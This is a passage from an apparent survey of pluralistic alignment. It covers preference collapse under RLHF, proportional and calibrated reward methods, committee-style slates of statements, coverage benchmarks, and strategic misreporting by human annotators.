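The term comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the base model can cause the collapse even when the reward model is perfect. At τ = 1 the formula reproduces the annotators' shares only if the base model gives both answers equally often. If 60% of annotators prefer B and the base model gives A 99 times as often as B, the trained model gives B only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers sampled pairs of answers from two real models, the models' odds were often this lopsided, while the reward models' preferences over the same pairs were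 much more even. Length may be part of the reason, since each additional word multiplies an answer's probability by another fraction.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It equals a cross-entropy term, which is large when the policy gives answers that the base model would rarely write, minus an entropy term, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Standard training gives both terms the weight τ. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight, α, and keeps τ for the other:

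π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(τ/α) · p(y)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and a small τ, the policy comes close to the annotators' shares and the base model has little influence.

Xiao and colleagues had proved that matching the reward model's preferences exactly requires an entropy term with a weight of 1 and no penalty for departing from the base model. But a language model trained that way would write nonsense, so they keep the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the base model. They tested the method on Llama 2 7B by comparing how the policy and the reward model split probability between paired answers. At τ = 1, the KL divergence between the two splits fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under their method, while the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (word pieces). At τ = 0.1, the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33. The test measures agreement with the reward model, so it does not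 show that the policy matched people's preferences.

Slocum and colleagues got their best results between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell as α rose. Quality may have fallen because much of the disagreement in their training data was error. Annotators in HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and exaggerating the majority removes random mistakes just as a majority vote does.

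With three or more answers, a model may still not give each group its share after the exaggeration is removed. In the two-group example, a uniform base model trained at τ = 1 gives A 29% of the time, B 58% and C 13%, although their shares of first choices are 51%, 49% and 0%. The percentages differ because the scores still follow the Borda order, whereas a group's share, as defined here, depends only on first choices.

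### Random dictatorship as a benchmark

Random dictatorship follows one randomly drawn annotator, so each answer's probability equals the share of annotators who rank it first. In the two-group example, it would give A 51% of the time and B 49%. In the three-group example, it would give the three answers 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. It is monotonic, because moving an answer up a ranking never lowers its share of first places. It also respects unanimity, because an answer that everybody ranks below another is nobody's first choice.

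The rule can lose a lot of average welfare because it counts only first choices, as in the earlier example with ten niche answers. Alipour and Goyal prove that the rule's distortion is at most the number of answers multiplied by e^η, but this limit is too loose to be much use for a model that can write millions of answers.

Random dictatorship also requires knowing people's favourites, and Kim et al. prove that pooled pairwise data do not reveal them. Their proof uses two populations that rank three answers differently but produce the same result in every pairwise contest.

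| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | One third each: X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; Z, X, Y | Two thirds: X, Y, Z; one third: Z, Y, X |
| X preferred to Y | 67% | 67% |
| X preferred to Z | 67% | 67% |
| Y preferred to Z | 67% | 67% |
| Share ranking X, Y, Z first | 33%, 33%, 33% | 67%, 0%, 33% |

Random dictatorship would choose Y a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. A method that receives only the pairwise shares must treat the two populations the same way, no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

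Developers who have estimated each person's preferences separately do not face this obstacle. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, when utilities are linear in an answer's features, one model can match random dictatorship's average effect on everybody's welfare without drawing a new dictator for each decision.

### Estimating shares from pairwise results

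Kim et al. aim for the closest approximation that pairwise data allow. Write w(y) for the share of annotators who rank y first. A method satisfies their axiom of population-proportional alignment if every answer gets at least a fraction α of its due:

π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every answer y

Here α may vary with the profile but must be greater than zero, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.

Their method starts from the fact that anybody who ranks y first prefers y to every other answer. So w(y) can't be larger than y's support in any contest, including its worst:

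u(y) = the lowest value of P(y ≻ z) over all other answers z

The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to u(y), the limit set by its lowest support. In the two-group example, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0 for C. In the three-group example, they are 40%, 35% and 25%. Whenever the limits add up to 100%, as they do in both examples, the method recovers the exact first-choice shares, because the true shares also add up to 100% and none can exceed its limit.

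The limits often add up to more. Suppose 40 annotators rank the answers A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, A, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share ranking it first | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Lowest pairwise support, u | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| Probability under the method | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| Probability divided by first-choice share | 0.74 | 1.78 | 0.74 |

B is the compromise that beats both A and C, so its limit is far above its true share, and the other two each receive only 74% of what they should get.

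A different population could have produced the same comparisons: 35 annotators who rank the answers A, C, B; 5 who rank them A, B, C; 25 who rank them B, A, C; and 35 who rank them B, C, A. In that population, 60% rank B first and nobody ranks C first, but the method still gives answer C 26% of the time. The axiom doesn't rule this out because it only prevents an answer's share from being too small.

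The fraction α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which here is 1/1.35, or 74%. Developers can calculate this minimum from the comparisons alone. It falls as the number of answers grows, and averaged 34% in simulated populations ranking 20 answers.

With M answers, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its due for every profile. If every pairwise contest is tied, the safest policy gives each answer probability 1/M. But half the annotators might rank one answer first while the other half rank it last. Its due is 1/2, so 1/M is only 2/M of that, or 2% with 100 answers.

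The method respects monotonicity and unanimity, and it limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. However, it does not protect against duplicates, which is a serious weakness for language models. If the model writes A twice in the three-group example and annotators split evenly between the copies, each copy's lowest support is still 40%, against C, so A's total probability rises from 40% to 57%. Random dictatorship would leave it at 40%.

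### Trading proportionality for majority support

No rule can satisfy population-proportional alignment and always choose a Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner never gives the second answer, so the 49% get no share of the model's answers.

Kim et al. therefore add a setting, γ, that moves the policy from one principle towards the other:

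π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(γ · u(y))

At γ = 0 this is the proportional policy. As γ grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest u. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest u, because its lowest support is above 50% and every other answer's is below 50%.

A given value of γ has more effect when the majority is clearer. At γ = 10, A's probability in the two-group example rises only from 51% to 56%, while B's probability in the case with the compromise answer rises from 44% to 88%.

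The researchers first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they sampled 100,000 comparisons. The win rate is the chance that people prefer the method's recommendation to a film picked at random. The proportionality score is the lowest ratio, across all films, of the probability that the method recommends a film to the share of people who ranked it first.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
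|---|---|---|
| Proportional policy (γ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |

Raising γ moved the policy smoothly from the first row to RLHF's figures. A method's proportionality score is zero if even one person's top-ranked film is never recommended, so a zero does not show how many people the method neglects. But the proportional policy beat a random choice only 60% of the time, and this lower win rate is a real drawback.

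They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One test used a question about favourite colour, with ten options and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups, one with 80% of the population and one with 20%. The groups disagreed in one test over whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, and in the other over whether the tone should be friendly or unfriendly. Win rates are against the untrained model.

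| Test | Proportional policy: win rate | Proportionality | DPO: win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

These results fall well short of what the theory predicts. With only two kinds of answer, the limits add up to 100%, so the proportionality score should have been 1 in the last two tests. The actual scores were 0.14 and 0.50. The high win rates suggest that the smaller group was the one underrepresented. If so, the model gave that group's kind of answer about 3% and 10% of the time instead of 20%. Part of the gap may be measurement error, since GPT-4.1 classified the answers.

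In the colour test, setting γ to 0.0001 cut the proportionality score from 0.088 to 0.024. Under the formula, a γ that small changes the odds between any two colours by at most 0.01%, so the drop must have come from the training procedure rather than the rule. Kim et al. nevertheless take the test as evidence that γ controls the trade-off in a language model.

### Several reward models instead of one

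Another approach keeps reward models but trains several that disagree with one another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of reward models, each with a weight, whose split on every pair of answers matches the population's split. If 70% of annotators prefer x to y, models with about 70% of the total weight should score x higher. Write P̂(x ≻ y) for that weight. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

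average of (P̂(x ≻ y) − P(x ≻ y))² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers from the base model.

In the two-group example, two reward models are perfectly calibrated together if one ranks A, B, C and has weight 0.51, and the other ranks B, C, A and has weight 0.49. Developers then train a separate policy on each. Preference collapse does less harm here, because even if each policy gives only the answer its reward model ranks first, the mixture still gives both answers. The method needs several judgements of each pair of answers, but unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it does not need groups or a record of who made each comparison.

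The number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators. If k annotators are drawn at random and their preferences are used as equally weighted reward models, the expected squared error on any pair is P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k models must do at least as well as this average, so 25 models are enough for ε = 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points.

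Even when there is only one prompt and the shares are known exactly, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The researchers therefore build the set one model at a time.

1. They train a reward model to match the observed share of annotators on each pair, instead of the majority's verdict.
2. They calculate how far the current set's split is from the observed share on every pair.
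3. They train a new reward model on those remaining errors, so it concentrates on the pairs that the set gets most wrong.
4. They add it to the set, readjust all the weights, and repeat.

The researchers trained eight models from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets. On prompts held back from training, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, even one that always sided with the majority. Adding more models helped less after about six.

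This benchmark is easy to beat when people are divided, because a single model puts all its weight on one side of every pair. Two opposite reward models with equal weights would predict a 50–50 split on every pair. They would contain no information about anybody's preferences, but would still beat the best single model on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the benchmark there is weak evidence that the method learns how preferences split. The results are better evidence on PersonalLLM (76%), whose preferences come from models, and Reddit TL;DR (84%), a set of human judgements of summaries.

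The reward models in each set also ranked new answers differently, and the differences were largest outside the Reddit data. Halpern and colleagues used the reward models to rank sampled answers but did not train a policy on each one, so it is still unknown how varied or how good the resulting answers would be.

The researchers acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right first-choice shares. In the example with X, Y and Z, a set of reward models that copies either population is perfectly calibrated for both. Yet sampling from one of these sets would give Y a third of the time, and sampling from the other would never give it. Fixing this requires asking annotators different questions, such as which of several answers is best.

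A calibrated set could also contain a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the models that disagree with the population unusually often, without making the set much less calibrated. The guarantee is informative only when the set is already close to calibrated and some reward model agrees with most annotators most of the time. In a deeply divided population, hardly any view would count as an outlier.

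All of these methods need good estimates of how opinion is divided, and current models may be weakest where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tests models' scores against human ratings on 500 comparisons. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.25 on the full set and 0.11 on the 325 comparisons with the most disagreement. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because average ratings vary less when people are evenly split, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

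### When a proportional model is a good idea

Proportional sampling does not give more people the answer they want. In the two-group example, a model that always gives A satisfies 51% of users, while a proportional model gives a randomly chosen user their favourite with probability 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50%. Each group now gets its favourite about half the time, whereas under the first model supporters of A always get theirs and supporters of B never do. Proportional sampling can also greatly reduce average utility. In the compromise case from the section on welfare, average utility is 0.73 under proportional sampling and 0.949 if the model always gives B.

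The reasons for giving each group its share are therefore fairness between groups and variety across many conversations. Variety matters most in creative work. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, and it kept using the same name for the doctor. No reader of a single story would mind, but millions of users would get nearly the same story. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues also single out creative work as a good use for sampling from a mixture of policies.

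Varied answers can also help with hard problems if a user can try several times. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, and only the less common one works. A collapsed model that always used the more common technique would keep failing, while a model that used both in proportion would have a 92% chance of using the right one at least once in five attempts.

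For advice on contested questions, the draw is open to the same objection as Nash learning's, because a user may get an answer most people reject. The draw is even harder to defend when a balanced answer was available. Halpern and colleagues say their method is not meant to make a model mirror the population on highly sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also warn that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias. If users are willing to state their preferences, the system can avoid the draw by choosing the policy that suits each of them.

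*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers another kind of proportionality, in which a single ranking rule gives groups their share over many decisions. A model's answers could then match the view of the 51 on some questions and the 49 on others, and everyone who asked the same question would get the same answer. But a group might not accept winning on questions it hardly cares about as compensation for losing on the ones that matter to it.

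Proportionality is unsuitable for questions with one right answer. If 10% of annotators prefer a false answer because it sounds more confident, a proportional model gives that answer to one user in ten. The problem is worse for safety, because a user can ask repeatedly. If 2% of annotators prefer an answer with dangerous instructions, a user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting them at least once. Developers therefore need to exclude false and dangerous answers before they divide the remaining probability among the groups. To do this, they must judge which disagreements are over values, because the comparisons do not record this.

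## Representing a population with a small set of answers

A model can show users several answers at once and let each person choose the one that suits them. In the two-group example, showing both A and B gives all 100 annotators their favourite. Neither a single answer nor drawing answers in proportion to their support can do this. In the three-group example, any two of the three answers include everybody's first or second choice.

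Voting theorists study the choice of a small set of answers as a committee election, in which voters fill several seats at once. When the seats go to written statements instead of candidates, researchers call the result a slate. A slate can be a menu for users to choose from or a summary of what a population thinks. These two uses call for different standards of fairness.

### Justified representation

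Suppose 100 people each approve or disapprove of every possible statement, and a slate has places for five of them. That is one place for every 20 people, so 20 people who all approve the same statement have a fair claim to a place. Justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group approves something on the slate. With n people and k places, the requirement applies to such groups of at least n/k people.

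A simple procedure always finds such a slate. It chooses the statement with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats with the people who are left. If 20 people shared an approved statement but approved none of the five chosen, their statement would have been available in every round, so each chosen statement must have had at least 20 supporters among the people left. Five rounds would then have set aside all 100 people, including these 20, so no such group can exist.

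The threshold can leave out a large group. With two places, a group needs 50 members, so if annotators in the two-group example approve only their favourites, the axiom covers the 51 who want A but not the 49 who want B. The procedure still chooses both answers in this case. With three places, the axiom covers both groups.

Justified representation also does not account for how much of the slate each opinion fills. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with two statements of equal length, one for each side, satisfies the axiom, but a reader would conclude that opinion was evenly divided.

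Balanced justified representation rules out this misleading slate. It applies when people rate statements, and it requires that they can be assigned to the slate's statements in equal numbers, apart from rounding. An assignment fails if, for some alternative statement and some rating level, at least n/k people all rate the alternative at or above that level and their own assigned statements below it.

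If a slate has ten places for 100 people, each statement represents ten of them. If 90 of the people hold opinion X, but five statements support X and five oppose it, only 50 supporters of X get a statement they agree with. The other 40 would all prefer another statement for X, and ten people are enough to claim one. The slate must therefore have nine statements for X and one against it.

That is sensible for a summary, where repetition shows how common an opinion is. The plain axiom is a better fit for a menu, where nine versions of one opinion waste the user's time.

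Stronger axioms for committee elections usually add up each person's ratings of everything on the slate, which can favour vague statements. Suppose two people each have a statement that expresses their view exactly, which they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Both people rate each of two vaguer statements 2. If the slate has two places, adding up ratings favours the vague pair, which gives each person a total of 4 instead of 3. The balanced axiom selects the specific pair because it counts only each person's rating of the one statement that represents them.

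### Writing the candidates as well as choosing them

An ordinary election starts with a list of candidates, but nobody can list every possible statement. Boehmer and colleagues build on a framework by Fish and co-authors, generative social choice, in which a language model performs two operations:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly one person would rate one statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

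With 100 people and five places, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Use the generative query to write the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating among the people who remain.
2. Use the discriminative query to find the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Add the statement to the slate, assign those 20 people to it and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

If both queries are exact, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. To see why, suppose 20 people rate their assigned statements below 5 but would all rate the same alternative statement at least 5. Consider the first round that removed any of them. All 20 were still present when it began, so the generative query could have returned the alternative, whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it did return must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone removed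 in that round rated it at least 5. At least one of the 20 was among them, which contradicts the assumption.

The guarantee assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings without error, finds the best of all possible statements and can consider everybody at once. With 100 people and five places, a generative query limited to 16 people's opinions at a time cannot guarantee even plain justified representation, however often developers use it. The counterexamples rely on many statements that each appeal to a few unrelated people. If preferences have a simpler structure, such as positions along a few political dimensions, random samples of people are enough with high probability. The required sample size does not depend on population size, but it grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of places.

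### Five statements for 100 people

In August 2024, researchers tried the procedure on abortion policy with 100 US residents. Participants described their views in free text and rated how well each of five example statements captured them, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The language model GPT-4o predicted participants' ratings and wrote new statements. When the researchers hid one of a person's ratings, GPT-4o's prediction of it was off by 0.93 points on average. The model was poor at finding people who could agree, so the researchers used clustering to group people with similar views. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each of several groups, and the procedure added the one with the best predicted ratings to the slate.

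Three of the five statements supported broad legal access to abortion, one opposed it in most cases, and one accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Under this favourable assignment, 84 of the 100 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

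A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and a single instruction to write five statements, and 78 people were equally satisfied with that slate. The procedure had a clearer advantage on fairness. The researchers looked for the largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other slate, in the sense of the balanced axiom. That group had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the simpler method's. Both are below the 20 needed for a violation, but the check covered only statements that the two methods had written.

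### Inexact queries and a limit on length

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of places with a limit on total length and divide the words equally among the people. With 160 words and 80 people, each person gets two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The procedure starts at the highest rating level and adds any statement with enough supporters at that level to cover its length. When it finds no more, it moves down one level.

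They also prove a weaker guarantee that holds when the query results contain errors. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, and each generated statement has at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible one. With 100 people and five statements of equal length, the guarantee protects groups of 25 instead of 20, and only when their assigned statements fall more than two levels short of what the group could have had. On the scale from the abortion study, a group that could have had "excellently" might get only "well". No procedure can improve on the two levels, and the group size is close to the best possible. The guarantee for GPT-4o in that study would be weaker still, because it depends on the largest error, and even the average error was nearly one level.

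Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, of the statements assigned to people, followed by the share of sampled alternative statements that revealed a violation of the balanced axiom.

| Texts | PROSE | One statement per cluster | Single prompt |
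|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 3.42 / 19% | 3.14 / 30% | 2.76 / 65% |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middling ratings only | 3.87 / 14% | 3.28 / 23% | 3.10 / 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 / 10% | 3.02 / 17% | 2.75 / 39% |
| City suggestions | 3.54 / 5% | 2.79 / 37% | 3.06 / 13% |

PROSE came first on all four, but none of the people who wrote these texts rated the statements. GPT-4o produced the slates and, with a different prompt, graded them. Its grades correlated only weakly with the ratings it had predicted while building the PROSE slates. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that the two sets of estimates of the same preferences cannot both be accurate. On the obesity reviews, the slates GPT-4o produced with no reviews in the prompt also scored higher (3.15) than those it produced with all the reviews in one prompt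 (2.75).

A slate can also consist of rankings, which matters if developers want a few reward models to stand in for many annotators. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, prove that k rankings can always preserve, apart from rounding, how often each answer appears near the top. The k rankings can also represent groups that share the same top few answers in proportion to their size. But for some collections of annotators' rankings, no set of k rankings can preserve, apart from rounding, the share of annotators who prefer one answer to the other in every pair. This limits how closely a small set of equally weighted reward models can match annotators' pairwise preferences.

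### Drawing several answers from one policy

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how many users a model can satisfy if it gives k answers and each user picks the best. The model satisfies a user if at least one of its answers is better than, or identical to, a rival model's single answer. For every k there is a policy from which k independent draws satisfy at least k/(k+1) of users on average, whatever the rival gives. This lower bound is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

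For k = 1, the Nash policy already gives this guarantee. For k = 2, the argument uses a game in which three players each draw one answer, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers its answer to both of the others. If all three use the same policy, each wins at most a third of the time. A standard result in game theory shows that the game has an equilibrium in which all three use the same policy and no player gains by switching to another. So no rival beats two draws from the equilibrium policy more than a third of the time.

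Drawing twice from the ordinary Nash policy does not achieve this. In the two-group example, that policy gives A on every draw. A rival that gives B wins with 49 annotators, so the model satisfies 51% instead of the possible 67%. Cai and Zheng construct populations in which this figure is arbitrarily close to 50% for every k.

The equilibrium policy for two draws answers A about 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%. A rival that answers A wins only with the 51 users who prefer A to B, and only when both draws are B, which happens with probability 0.51 × 0.495², or 12.5%. A rival that answers B or C also wins 12.5% of the time, so the policy satisfies 87.5% of users against any of the three.

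Both draws can be the same answer, however, so a quarter of users still don't see their favourite. A model that always showed both A and B would avoid this. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because the number of possible sets of answers grows exponentially with k, which makes a policy that chooses whole sets much harder to train.

No method can improve on k/(k+1) in general. If there are a huge number of possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common, then any k answers and a rival answer are interchangeable, so exactly one user in k + 1 prefers the rival to all k.

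Developers must choose k before training, because the guarantee weakens if users see fewer answers than planned. If a model trained to give nine answers gives only one, the guarantee falls from 90% to 10%. For k above 1, there is no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium.

### Finding one statement that most groups can accept

A citizens' assembly that wants to issue a joint declaration needs a single statement. The Habermas machine (Tessler et al., 2024) writes candidate statements from the members' opinions and selects one with the Schulze voting rule, which always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a slight majority can then override everyone else.

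One proposal is the proportional veto core, an idea from Moulin's work on voting in the early 1980s. The core contains every statement that no group can block. A group with a share s of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − s of all alternatives. For example, a group with 30% of the people needs a set containing more than 70% of the alternatives.

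In the two-group example, suppose A, B and C each make up a third of the alternatives. The group of 49 prefers both B and C to A. Together these are 67% of the alternatives, and the group needs only 51% to block an answer, so it blocks A. The group of 51 prefers only A to B, which is 33% of the alternatives when it needs 49%, so it cannot block B. The two groups together block C. The core therefore selects B, the balanced answer, although A is the Condorcet winner.

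When there are unlimited possible statements, a group's blocking power depends on how often a chosen source, such as a language model, writes statements the group prefers. If the source writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the 51 can block B and the 49 can no longer block A. Whoever chooses the source can therefore change the result.

Chooi and colleagues defend this dependence with an example. Suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If that minority makes up more than 1% of the population, it can block the insult, because it prefers the other 99% of statements. A rule that is independent of clones treats interchangeable neutral summaries as one option, so the insult wins if a slim majority prefers it.

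The algorithm looks for a statement close to the core by sampling people and statements, then having each sampled person in turn strike out an equal share of the statements, starting with those they like least. The number of questions depends on the accuracy required, not on population size, and no method needs substantially fewer in the worst case. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that a group could block by a wide margin. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground did well, but they did much less well when the model was not properly tuned to the population.

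Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead build the statement piece by piece, searching for the text that best suits the least satisfied person. Their method did better than the Habermas machine by that measure.

### How many views models cover

A single answer can also describe several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls presenting every reasonable answer to a question "Overton pluralism". The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public debate. Training may already encourage this kind of pluralism to some extent. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that aligned models write longer answers that combine material from several of the base model's answers, so each answer retains some of the variety that would otherwise be lost.

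In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many views answers from current models cover. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

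Each model covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 17%. Together, the eight models covered only 69%, counting a view as covered if any of them represented it.

These scores give a rare view as much weight as a common one. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only two of them, the most common (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 33%. If each view were weighted by its share of supporters, the same answer would score 66%. With this weighting, the models averaged 48%, less than the 52% they would have scored by covering only the most common view on each question.

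The demanding measure may explain part of this result. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, making an average of 4 harder to reach. People may also rate an answer lower when it includes their view alongside five others. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not describe the newest systems.

A model can cover many views and still seem politically slanted. Among the seven models that also had scores for political slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

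Surveys on this scale are expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. Its average error was 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's ratings of the other models. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but they calculated it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. The correlation between the eight automated scores and the eight human ones is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with the automated judge but seventh with people.

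*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real discussions and found that the answers' coverage of those claims fell once the user's belief was known. A score based on neutral questions may therefore overstate the coverage that users with strong opinions get.

### Where several answers do not help

Every method that predicts agreement can fail the people it is meant to protect. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct 50% for the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of coverage that met their survey's criteria, and none measured coverage separately for subgroups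 or countries.

In generative social choice, a prediction error of this kind could assign a minority to a statement that its members dislike, even though their predicted ratings for it are high. One safeguard is to have people vote on both the slate and participants' own statements, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the representation requirement. This replaces predictions with real votes where errors matter most, but people must read and judge many more statements.

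Users may want only one answer. Each additional answer takes time to read, and the benefit shrinks quickly. In Cai and Zheng's guarantee, a second answer adds 17 percentage points and a tenth adds less than one. Cai and Zheng suggest that a smaller model could choose among the k answers using what it knows about the user. This saves reading time, but the answer the user sees again depends on a prediction about them.

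A set of answers is less useful when an AI agent has to act for a group. The agent can show one user five travel plans and book the one they choose. But if it manages a shared budget for the 51 and the 49, and A and B are two ways to spend the same money, it can carry out only one of them. Showing both helps people understand the choice, but the group still needs a rule for making it.

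## Annotators who misreport their preferences

Every guarantee so far assumes that annotators report what they really prefer. An annotator who cares how the model turns out can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting.

The Borda count is not strategyproof. In the two-group example, B wins with 149 points, ahead of A with 102 and C with 49. Suppose the 51 annotators who want A falsely rank C above B. A keeps its 102 points, C rises to 100 and B falls to 98, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that RLHF gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. In this example, though, at least 48 of the 51 have to lie for A to win, so no single annotator could change the result.

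If three of the 49 then retaliate by ranking C first, C wins with 103 points. Those three prefer C to A, so they also gain by lying. But all 100 annotators prefer B to C, and B would have won if everyone had been honest.

The first lie leaves the three answers with almost equal scores, so the KL penalty can make it risky. With a uniform base model and τ = 0.1, the trained model gives A only 43% of the time, and it gives C, the answer the 51 like least, 33% of the time. In the compromise case from the section on welfare, where the 51 like B nearly as much as A, lying cuts their average utility from 0.90 to 0.68. In the lopsided case, it raises their average utility from 0.10 to 0.47. At τ = 0.01, the model gives A 93% of the time, and lying raises their average utility in both cases.

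In the two-group example, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under Nash learning, because A wins both its contests whatever the 49 report. Annotators can gain in the three-group example, where Nash learning without a KL penalty gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. If ten of the 40 annotators who rank A first instead report B, A, C, the shares become 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The ten raise A's share by ranking it second, which is possible because Nash learning violates monotonicity.

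### What no rule can achieve

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem has no general solution. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings. If at least three alternatives can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

A language model gives its answers with certain probabilities, so Gibbard's extension to lotteries applies. A strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's report or can only choose between two fixed alternatives. If the lottery must also choose any answer that everybody ranks first, the only strategyproof option is random dictatorship.

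Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two answers, and an annotator usually compares two at a time. But each comparison also affects the reward model's scores for other answers, so a false report about answers B and C can decide whether answer A wins.

The theorem also assumes that people may hold any ranking. If their preferences are single-peaked, as they might be over length, a rule that chooses the median annotator's favourite is strategyproof. Someone who wants shorter answers than the median annotator cannot move the median by asking for even shorter ones.

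Finally, the theorem proves only that some annotator could gain by lying in at least one profile. It does not show how often such profiles arise or whether the annotator could recognise one.

### How much damage one annotator can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine methods that learn each annotator's preferences separately. They assume that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that a dishonest annotator answers every comparison as if they weighted those features differently. They show that two existing methods for diverse feedback, MaxMin-RLHF and a method by Zhong and colleagues (2024) that maximises average welfare, are not strategyproof.

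Suppose a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF must give either X, with features (0.5, 0.5), or Y, with features (0.75, 0). The first annotator has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0.5, 0.5). X gives both of them 0.5, while Y gives them 0.75 and 0.375, so max-min chooses X. If the first annotator claims weights of (1, −1), X appears to give that annotator 0, and max-min switches to Y.

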